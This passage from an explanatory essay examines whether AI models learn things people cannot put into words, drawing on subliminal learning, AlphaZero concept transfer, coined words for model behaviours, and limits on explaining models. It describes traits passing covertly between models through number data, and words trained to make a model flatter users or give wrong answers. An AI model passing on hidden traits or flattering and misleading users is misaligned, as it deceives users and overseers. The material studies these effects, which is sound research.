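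loss for an instruction = constant + average divergence between the teacher's answer probabilities and those the instruction produces

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise, so the teacher's own instruction gives the lowest possible loss. Hu and colleagues argue that under mild conditions no other instruction gives a loss that low. In principle, then, a large enough set of numbers identifies the exact sentence about cats.

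No one can try every possible sentence, so the SALVE method searches for an instruction indirectly. It first puts 128 adjustable vectors where the instruction's words would go and trains them to predict the numbers. It then asks the model to repeat its instructions, which makes it translate the vectors into English. Finally, it builds the English instruction one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that predict the numbers best. One resulting instruction began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

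SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. An earlier method that also gets words from the model succeeded in 7, and seven other methods succeeded in none. In one of those seven, GPT-5.4-mini proposed instructions based on examples of the numbers, and it produced "a strict numeric puzzle solver". Compared with using no instruction, SALVE's instructions improved prediction about three quarters as much as the true instruction did. SALVE was less reliable when the researchers had created the trait by adding a vector to the teacher's activations.

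In subliminal learning, the numbers transmit a preference that is easy to state, such as loving cats, and a computer could list every small bias in the digits. People cannot see why a preference for cats should make some numbers more likely than others, but if Hadley and Gultepe are right, the only reason is the accidental features of one network's parameters.

### Discovery or artefact?

The patterns in all these cases might be by-products of the data or the network that tell us nothing about the world. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that non-robust features might be real regularities that people can't perceive, or artefacts of the way networks process images. He thinks that even artefacts may be useful. Lens flare, for example, comes from light scattering inside the camera. It can mislead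 someone who takes it for an object in the scene, but someone who knows how it arises can use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner concludes that researchers need a theory of which artefacts networks produce and when to trust them.

His point weakens the objection but also limits what we can conclude from the frog experiment. The faint patterns predicted the labels of new photographs, so they were more than errors. But the new photographs came from the same collection as the originals, so the patterns could reflect how people gathered and shrank those pictures as easily as how frogs look.

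In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) distinguishes two kinds of success that look alike from outside. In the first, a network relies on subtle features of its training and test data that do not hold elsewhere. Researchers name such networks after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading unintended cues from the people around him. Boge worries about the second kind, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. Here a network succeeds by using features that do hold elsewhere but that no human has a concept for, so scientists could predict phenomena that they do not understand.

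Boge credits such a network with "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts of its own. These are internal structures that serve some of the functions concepts serve for people, but fail in situations where concepts would not. He thinks a network without real concepts would probably be unable to explain its findings to us. SALVE is a partial counterexample, since the model described in words what 128 trained vectors had picked up from the numbers, though English already had the words it needed.

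Researchers can test whether a pattern holds elsewhere. The retinal signal is weaker but still present in other populations, and five of its likely components reappeared in photographs that were not used to find them. Models can still detect recorded race at new hospitals, although those hospitals may share the practices that reveal it. Metamers generated from one network are mostly unrecognisable to others. Subliminal learning usually fails when the teacher and student come from different models, though Hu and colleagues cite recent work in which a trait passed between models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

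The retina is therefore the best candidate for an Actually Smart Hans, and also the case where people have made the most progress in finding words for the patterns. Boge writes that no human has the relevant concept "yet". The problem he raises concerns what people understand at a given time, so even a clear example would not show that anything is completely ineffable.

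## Can people be taught what a superhuman model has learned?

Humans may be able to learn a concept that no human has yet. Hofweber proposes an incommunicability test to distinguish truths we haven't grasped yet from truths we can't grasp. The test considers a creature that grasps some truth and has also mastered our language. If the creature could never communicate that truth to us, the truth is beyond us in principle. Otherwise, we only needed help to grasp it.

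With help, people could talk about things they couldn't refer to on their own. Suppose an alien can refer to objects too distant ever to have affected us. If it told us its name for one of them, we could use that name, just as people can talk about Socrates because others passed his name down. The alien might lend us a word for an unfamiliar property in the same way. Hofweber invents the word "wallereanesfsa" as an example, and he thinks someone who borrowed it might state a truth without understanding it.

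Unlimited borrowing would make the test trivial, because the alien could name an entire truth "Bob" and we could then say that Bob is true. Hofweber therefore rules out names for whole facts. He thinks the real worry is a truth that requires a form of representation human minds lack. For example, it isn't clear how a sentence that only gives an object a property could state that one thing happened because of another. People state this with the word "because", which joins two sentences. Hofweber calls truths that need a structure our minds cannot supply, if there are any, structurally ineffable. No alien could convey them to us.

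The networks that outplay people at board games cannot explain their moves in words, so researchers have to find out what a network has learned and work out how to teach it. If people learn it, then it can be communicated, but a failure is ambiguous because the researchers may have found the wrong thing or taught it badly.

### Searching AlphaZero for new chess ideas

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between the network's representations and human chess concepts.

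In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The paper was published in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The search started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent of the points in a match between them.

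For each position, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with continuations that its search had rated as worse. They then looked for a concept vector v that distinguishes the two:

score of a position = sum of the products of matching entries in v and the activation vector

The preferred continuation must score higher at every step. Among the vectors that meet this condition, the researchers chose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most entries at zero.

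Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. Its activation vectors after the first and second moves are (3, 1) and (4, 2) in the preferred continuation, and (1, 1) and (2, 3) in the worse one. The vector (1, 0) meets the condition because it gives scores of 3 and 4 for the preferred continuation and 1 and 2 for the worse one. The vector (0, 1) does not, because it gives 1 and 2 against 1 and 3. One of the layers the researchers searched produces 16,384 numbers. They reversed the condition for plans that work by preventing something.

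Many of the resulting vectors would stand for known concepts or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers collected new positions that fitted the vector and split them randomly into training and test sets. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 per cent of the time. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on the training positions, then checked its moves on the test positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

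This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to their rule for choosing a student, so the removed concepts were not necessarily impossible to teach. But because the filter favoured concepts that are easy to pass on, the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers found the main directions along which activation vectors vary, separately for AlphaZero's games and for games between human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt its vector more accurately than the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

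A related measurement had suggested there was something new to find. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games spread across 8,269 independent directions, and positions from human games across 7,857. The board descriptions that the network takes as input showed almost no such difference. However, this measurement and the novelty score both depend on AlphaZero's network, which trained on its own games and may simply draw finer distinctions among positions of that kind. A high novelty score therefore doesn't prove that no grandmaster has ever had the idea.

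### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The four players had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

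| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

All four players improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

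The evidence is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error, or typical margin of error, of 0.12. But its published counts show eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error instead of seven times. A second check leaves out the three concepts with no change. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the other ten would be rises about 5 per cent of the time.

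The study also had no comparison group, so it could not rule out that seeing AlphaZero's solutions simply led the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, who routinely look for unusual ideas. A group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to test this explanation.

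The student networks did have such a comparison, and those trained on a concept's positions improved more on that concept than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on the random positions, so the chosen examples may have taught better chess in general as well as the concept. This could also explain the grandmasters' improvement.

### Solving the puzzle without naming the idea

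The players could explain individual moves. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. White could then give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White is better after this exchange, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

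Anyone who knows the rules of chess can follow this explanation, but it is hard to say what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. In another, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position, but say that their explanations may not capture it fully and that the exact link between the puzzles is not immediately clear. Their description would also fit much ordinary chess. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

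The researchers also tried to define the concept by its relations to familiar ones, and found links to control of space and to recapturing pieces. Those links give a reader some idea of when the concept matters, but no one could use them to choose a move.

The experiment therefore gives modest evidence that people can acquire AlphaZero's knowledge through examples, but much less evidence that they can put it into words. Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles to avoid the problem of language, and their method produces no written description of a concept. A player who finds the right move may have grasped a truth about the position or acquired a skill, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

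### Inventing words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues instead think people should coin new words for concepts that only machines have, and teach machines new words for concepts that only people have. A word lets speakers refer to a complicated idea quickly and combine it with others, as "house" gives English "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word has to be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be used, while a word as broad as "thing" conveys little.

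New words may also keep researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017, OpenAI researchers described a single unit in a network as a "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word would have reminded everyone that the network's version of sentiment probably differs from ours. They acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. The same is true of Hofweber's borrowed word "wallereanesfsa". Hewitt and colleagues expect people to learn only concepts they could already grasp with some help.

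To teach a language model a new word, researchers add one token to its vocabulary. They put the token in prompts and show the model pairs of answers, one that fits the intended meaning and one that does not. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent the new token, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

In one experiment, the new word was meant to make answers more varied. When researchers asked Google's Gemma model to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7. Even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20 per cent of the time. Adding the word made the guesses much more varied.

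Another experiment went in the opposite direction, from machine to human. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scorers. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. For example, it gave an effusive recipe for tiramisu in the first case and refused to give one in the second. The researchers could describe this preference in ordinary English, though the small gap in scores suggests that the word captured only part of it.

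### Asking a model what its new word means

A model can sometimes define such a word itself. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* tests this with seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or giving wrong answers. The researchers trained each word on 2,100 examples that showed the behaviour without describing it. They then asked Gemma what each word meant and replaced the word with that definition in new prompts.

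They measured how far this moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples:

share of the gap closed = (result − normal behaviour) ÷ (training examples − normal behaviour)

For instance, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. A prompt that produced answers averaging 22 sentences would close about half the gap. A result above 100 per cent means that the prompt moved the answers past the average of the training examples.

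| Behaviour | New word | Gemma's definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Although Gemma had seen only examples, its definitions worked almost as well as the words on average. The clearest failure was its definition of the word that made it use "like" about once every eleven words. A person could define that word in a sentence, so the weak result reflects Gemma's description rather than a limit of English.

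A definition can also have the right effect on the model but mislead a human reader. Gemma defined the word for wrong answers as a lack of "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", often with missing words or random characters. A reader would expect gibberish, but the researchers had trained the word on answers that were merely incorrect. Definitions of this word still produced more wrong answers than the word itself did.

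The odd synonym "lack", which Gemma suggested for a word that produces single-sentence answers, shows the same problem. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, also gave shorter answers, and its median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Conversely, Gemma listed "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy" as synonyms for the word that produces long answers. These would tell a person what the word means, but the first synonym in the test had no useful effect on the model.

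The test therefore shows whether a definition communicates something to a model, but not whether it does so to a person, as Hofweber's test requires. The seven behaviours are also a poor source of unfamiliar concepts, since researchers had created all of them by giving instructions in English. This makes the definitions easy to check, but people already understood each word before Gemma explained it.

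Another word in the study is closer to a machine's own concept, because the researchers trained it on answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigned higher probability. This quality is much harder to recognise than brevity or flattery. They trained the word together with words for short answers and answers containing numbers, and could then ask for different combinations of the three. A few examples in the prompt did not give general control over the quality, so a concept that one method fails to teach may still be taught by another.

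### Turning a pattern into a hypothesis

People can check a description of what a model has learned without relying on the model. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a network to predict from a mug shot whether a judge would jail a defendant before trial. They altered images of faces to change the network's prediction and asked people what differed between the versions. The answers suggested two features, how well-groomed a person looked and how heavy or full the face was. Other people then rated real mug shots for these features. Judges had been less likely to jail defendants rated as more well-groomed or fuller-faced.

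Once the pattern had a name, people could look for it in photographs, argue about it and find that it was wrong. This is stronger evidence of communication than a definition that works only on the model that produced it. Delavari and colleagues used a similar method on retinal photographs, and some of the hypotheses they drew from altered images also held for new eyes.

Both studies found features that people could describe in familiar words, but people had not known that these features mattered. The method is less suited to patterns that nobody has a name for, because someone has to look at the altered images and say what has changed. A few named features may also account for only some of what the network uses to make its predictions.

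### What would count as a failure to communicate?

The grandmasters did not improve on five of AlphaZero's 13 concepts, although another network had learned from examples of the same kind. We would expect this if some concepts were ineffable, but chance could also explain it. Suppose studying the examples raised a player's chance of solving each puzzle from 25 to 50 per cent. With four puzzles before and four after, the player would still show no improvement about a third of the time. Across 13 concepts, we would then expect four or five apparent failures even if the players had learned something about every concept.

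A failure to teach people a pattern would be convincing only if the pattern made correct predictions in new situations, which would rule out an artefact, and if other networks could learn it from the same lessons. The failure would also have to persist with different learners and with far more practice than the grandmasters had. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, so that they can find out why their plans fail.

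Even then, the pattern might just be too large for people to hold in mind. If it combined thousands of weak, easily stated cues, it would be de facto ineffable, like the distances between all the grains of sand on Earth. To support a claim of structural ineffability, researchers would need evidence that breaking the pattern into smaller parts does not help, because people lack a way to represent how the parts fit together.

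Hofweber's test also requires a teacher that speaks our language. Language models meet this condition better than AlphaZero does, but a model that says it cannot explain something may be wrong about what people can understand. It may also lack access to its own internal states, which researchers can sometimes describe when the model cannot. Its claim would be more credible if it had already taught people many unfamiliar ideas in the same field and failed only with this one. None of these experiments had such a teacher, because AlphaZero could not talk and, in most of the tests of new words, Gemma was explaining behaviour that people had chosen.

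## Is the obstacle only length?

The simplest objection to the idea that a model holds something inexpressible is that its parameters fit in a finite file. Given the file, the rules for using it and unlimited time, anyone could work out the model's response to any question with pencil and paper, using only ordinary arithmetic.

A complete statement of how the model computes therefore exists. But researchers found with the modular addition network that having such a statement is not the same as understanding it. A separate question is whether a list of parameters also describes what a model has learned about the world.

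### Reciting a model aloud

Reciting a trillion parameters would take much less than 32,000 years if we count information instead of numbers. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that people speak at about 39 bits per second. For a trillion parameters, this gives

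10¹² × 3.6 bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 9.2 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or about 2,900 years without a break.

The figure of 3.6 bits comes from small models that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 per string. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down the strings with the model's help, and subtracted this from the number needed without it. As they added more strings, the amount each model memorised levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

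The result measures how much random data a model can memorise, which is different from the length of its file. These models used 16 bits per parameter, and reciting a trillion parameters at that precision would take about 13,000 years. The largest model in the experiment had 20 million parameters, so applying the result to a trillion extrapolates by a factor of 50,000. The result also depends on the set-up. A similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would cut the recital to around 640 years. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on made-up facts instead of random strings.

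For the speaking rate, Coupé and colleagues recorded 170 people reading the same 15 texts aloud in 17 languages. They multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, which they estimated from how hard it is to predict a syllable from the one before it in the same word. This average ranged from 4.8 bits per syllable in Basque to 8 in Vietnamese. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* compares 8 bits to guessing which of 256 syllables will come next. People tend to speak more slowly in languages with more information per syllable, so the overall information rates are similar.

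A commenter on Language Log's *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception* (2019) pointed out that this kind of information concerns how predictable the sounds are and has nothing to do with their meaning. Predictability and meaning are still related, since Coupé and colleagues found that languages with more bits per syllable also tend to express the same content in fewer syllables. But the speakers were reading ordinary prose that they had practised. A random digit carries about 3.3 bits, so someone reading out three digits a second would convey only 10 bits per second and need more than 11,000 years.

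The recital could therefore take from several hundred years to more than ten thousand. A million people reading different parts at the same time could finish the 2,900-year version in about 26 hours, but none of them would understand the model any better. For that, they would need a shorter, or at least better organised, description.

### The shortest possible description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of "01" repeated a million times. The string has two million characters, but a program of fewer than 70 characters can produce it.

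Most long strings have no such shortcut, because there are too few short programs. A program is itself a string of bits, and Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, counts those with at most k bits:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs that are at least ten bits shorter than the strings. Since each program produces only one string, fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more, and fewer than one in 500,000 by 20 bits or more.

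A trained model's file is not a random string, so it could have a much shorter description. Morris and colleagues note that other researchers have compressed language models to fewer than two bits per parameter while keeping much of their usefulness, though the smaller models do not behave identically. Nobody can calculate how short the description could be, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists.

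The experiment with random strings does limit how short a complete description of its models can be. Such a description would let people recover about 3.6 bits of random data per parameter, and random data can almost never be described in fewer bits, so the description of the model can't be much shorter than that. Ordinary text, unlike random strings, has patterns. Morris and colleagues found that once there was too much text for a model to memorise, it began to learn reusable patterns instead. Those patterns might take far less space to describe, but nobody knows how much less.

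Even the shortest description might explain nothing. A short program could recreate the modular addition network's file exactly by generating the training examples, setting the same random starting values and repeating the training. Nobody would learn about the circles from reading that program. This approach doesn't shorten a large language model's file, because the program would have to include the training text. Morris and colleagues mention a 32-gigabyte model trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 200 times the model's size.

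### What a short explanation leaves out

Several recent theorems concern the trade-off between simple explanations and accurate ones. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler program that imitates a model, and proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must give a different output for at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that always agreed with the model would be a complete description of it. The theorem doesn't establish how often the explanation is wrong, which could be once in a billion cases or half the time.

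A short explanation can be very good without being exact. "Add the two numbers and start again from 0 at 113" correctly predicts nearly all of the modular addition network's answers. It doesn't give the network's score for each possible answer, but the five circles account for most of the variation in those scores. A description that gave every digit of every score would be far longer and would explain little more about how the network adds.

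Rao also calculates how long an explanation might have to be if a model's output changes smoothly with its inputs. Let d be the number of inputs, L the fastest rate at which the output can change, and δ the largest error allowed. For a fixed number of inputs, the length needed is at most proportional to

(L/δ)ᵈ × log(L/δ)

If we ignore the logarithm, halving the allowed error multiplies this limit by 2ᵈ, which is 4 for two inputs and about 1,000 for ten. But this is an upper limit for every function of this kind, and many of them, such as the sum of all the inputs, have much shorter explanations.

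Suzuki and Wang prove a lower limit that also takes into account how well a model performs. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, it is

surprise at the right answer + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer, given the question

The surprise is −log₂ of the probability the model gives the right answer, so a probability of 1/1,024 means a surprise of 10 bits. The explanation must be completely faithful, meaning a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probabilities to any desired precision. Those probabilities can then be used to encode the right answer in about as many bits as the surprise. The explanation and the code together reproduce the answer, so their combined length can't be less than the length of the answer's shortest description.

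If the right answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the surprise is 10 bits, the explanation must be nearly 1,000 bits long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that when the right answers are complex, a model cannot both perform well and have a completely faithful explanation that people can interpret. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter.

The limit is mild for a single answer, because the required explanation is never much longer than the answer. A thousand bits is only about 140 characters. The limit is stricter when one explanation has to cover a whole model. Suppose a model correctly answers a million unrelated factual questions, and each answer contains 20 bits that the question doesn't supply. A complete explanation would need 20 million bits, or nearly three million characters. That would fill several books, but each fact could be easy to understand.

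Suzuki and Wang assume that people can't interpret an explanation that is too long. They consider the objection that a long but repetitive text is easy to understand, and reply that such a text would have a short equivalent. Their reply doesn't cover an encyclopaedia, which has no short equivalent but people can understand one article at a time.

Complex answers do not always require a long explanation either. The results of 1,000 fair coin tosses usually have a complexity of nearly 1,000 bits, but the best possible model gives heads and tails equal odds, and "equal odds" explains that model completely. The inequality still holds because the surprise is also 1,000 bits. A long explanation is necessary only when the answers are complex and the model predicts them well. Suzuki and Wang expect both conditions to hold for the tasks that large models perform, but acknowledge that no calculation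 can confirm this. Their theorem also doesn't cover explanations that are only partly faithful.

### Losing information on the way to words

People also have trouble describing their own experiences. *Now is the time*, a paper on methods for studying experience, summarises a theory that explains this as a loss of information. The theory defines the richness of an experience as the amount of information in it, and its ineffability as the amount lost at later stages. Working memory loses some because it settles into a limited number of stable patterns. Putting the memory into words loses more, and so does communicating it to someone who thinks differently.

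Suppose someone can distinguish 1,024 equally common shades but has only eight colour words, each covering 128 of them. Seeing a shade gives the person 10 bits of information, but naming it passes on only 3. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) makes a similar argument with much larger numbers. The optic nerve carries tens of millions of bits per second, while people can consciously report at most a few hundred.

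The same arithmetic applies to a model's internal state, whether or not the model experiences anything. At 16 bits per number, one of Kimi K3's activation vectors takes up 114,688 bits, about 13 times as many as a 500-token description can hold. So even a description of that length that recovers most of the vector's variance leaves out most of its bits, though many of those bits may encode decimal places too small to affect the model much.

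Unlike a person's experience, an activation vector can stay available after the event. Researchers can save it, compare it with later ones and keep adding to the description. Reading the vector aloud would take about 49 minutes at the average speaking rate. In the theory, as in Cheng's account, another obstacle is the mismatch between separate words and what they are meant to describe, here the high-dimensional structure of experience. But a computer stores each number in a vector with a finite number of digits, so a finite description can reproduce the vector exactly.

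The loss between speaker and listener is harder to avoid, since a person may get less from a description of a vector than a network trained to rebuild the vector would. Still, the theory measures how much information a particular message loses, and a longer message or a better-informed listener would reduce that loss. The theory gives no reason to think any of the information is completely ineffable.

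### Proofs that nobody can survey

Some mathematical proofs are complete but too long for anyone to take in. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. They showed that the smallest map that needed a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, then used a computer to show that none of those arrangements could appear in such a map. Philosophers call a proof unsurveyable if no one can check it from beginning to end. But people could still follow the plan of this proof, though they had to leave many of the cases to a machine.

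On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some of the proofs are also in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 formalised results. A Lean check shows that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. OpenAI has acknowledged that the proofs that aren't in Lean may contain errors.

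Some of the results are much easier to state than to prove. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich explained the result's importance in a few sentences, quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that becomes ever thinner, while the new proof excludes them from an entire strip. He thought a human who had proved it would deserve an instant Fields Medal (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*).

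The arguments themselves can be much harder to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of its writer who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Tom's Hardware reports that checking the results could take years, and that mathematicians may be unable to build on them because they don't know how the model reached them.

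For many mathematicians, a correct proof is not enough. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao shared a statement calling for a return to science centred on human understanding. More than two dozen Fields medallists had also warned in an open letter that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

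An unintelligible paper may be badly written or wrong, so these reactions don't show that the proofs are beyond human understanding. Proofs that have passed a Lean check are a better test. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI released ten such proofs in August, with a 249-page manuscript. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness but credits the model with the arguments. If mathematicians can rewrite proofs like these so that their colleagues understand why the results are true, the difficulty was in the presentation. If they repeatedly fail, the case for a human limit would be stronger.

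A network's parameters are harder to interpret than a formal proof. Every symbol in a Lean proof has a definition, but nobody has defined what each parameter in a network stands for.

### Concepts, tools and other people

Inventing concepts lets people understand more than they can hold in mind at once. If an idea takes 1,000 words to explain and comes up 200 times, spelling it out each time takes 200,000 words. Defining a new word once and using it 200 times takes about 1,200. This saves space only when an idea recurs, because the definition also takes words. Similarly, Rao proves the standard result that changing the programming language alters the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. So no choice of vocabulary can make most long strings short.

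Tools help differently, by handling details that nobody needs to remember. Appel and Haken did not have to memorise every arrangement of countries, and researchers can measure the effect of changing one of a model's parameters without memorising them all.

People can also divide the work and rely on one another's results. If reading one page aloud takes three minutes, the 2,900-year recital would fill about 500 million pages. Suppose different people each summarised 100 pages in one, and others then summarised the summaries the same way. Five rounds would reduce everything to a single page. From there, a reader could reach any original page in five steps and see roughly where it fitted, though nobody would know the whole text.

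This only works if the text can be summarised. A summary of random digits could do little more than copy a few and leave out the rest. Models that do well on new inputs must have learned patterns of some kind, so there is something to summarise. Researchers still don't know how much of a large model can be broken into parts that make sense separately, and making the file shorter would not answer that question.

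## Is a model's knowledge the kind of thing that can be stated?

A better summary of a model would help only if the model holds something that a summary can state. One objection to the idea of inexpressible knowledge is that it rests on a category mistake, which is applying a question to the wrong kind of thing, such as asking how much Tuesday weighs. On this view, it makes sense to ask whether something can be stated only if it is true or false. A photograph of a dog is neither, and nor is the ability to swim. If an activation vector is like a photograph or a skill, then it contains no truth that people have failed to state.

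Hofweber limits ineffability to conceptual representation, the kind found in thoughts and sentences. He also sets aside the effects that words fail to produce. Someone who says that words can't express how happy they are can still describe it well enough as "very, very happy", but the description can't make the listener feel the same way. Words may also be unable to get someone onto the last flight to Raleigh. Hofweber counts neither failure as a limit on describing reality.

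### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi popularized the idea that people know things they cannot tell. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gave the example of a cyclist who cannot say how she keeps her balance. He attributed this to how people direct their attention. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular movements. If she turned her full attention to those movements, she could no longer ride.

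Polanyi thought people recognise faces in a similar way. Any description of a friend would probably fit millions of strangers, yet most people could pick out the friend at a glance. British police built pictures of suspects from a file of 550 facial characteristics, but even these pictures were only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs was unsure when shown photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

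The details can still be described. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some of what a cyclist does. He also cited an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. They came to expect the shock after those syllables but could not correctly identify them when asked. Once people knew which syllables mattered, they could easily notice them.

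The rule for balancing in a steady turn is also easy to state:

radius of the turn = speed² ÷ (9.8 × tangent of the angle of lean)

The speed is in metres per second and the radius in metres. A cyclist who leans 10 degrees at 5 metres per second has to follow a curve with a radius of about 14 metres. At twice the speed, the radius is four times as large. Most cyclists have never seen this formula, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

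Polanyi argued that a pupil always has to discover something the teacher could not tell him. But the teacher's words may describe the skill correctly and only fail to produce it, just as an accurate description of a flight to Raleigh doesn't take anyone there. Early AI researchers had trouble even describing what experts knew. According to Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, one of their main obstacles was extracting experts' knowledge to put into programs, a problem they called "Feigenbaum's bottleneck".

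Part of Polanyi's account applies to networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke lines in about the right place using a count that was not among the things it was ready to report. But a cyclist rides worse when she starts thinking about her muscles, while a network works just as well when researchers record its activation vectors. This makes a network's unspoken knowledge easier to investigate than a person's.

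Polanyi also claimed more broadly that all understanding is tacit, because no statement can fully explain how to apply it to experience. If he is right, the claim applies to a weather report as much as to a neural network, so it gives no special reason to think that a model's knowledge cannot be stated.

### Knowing how and knowing that

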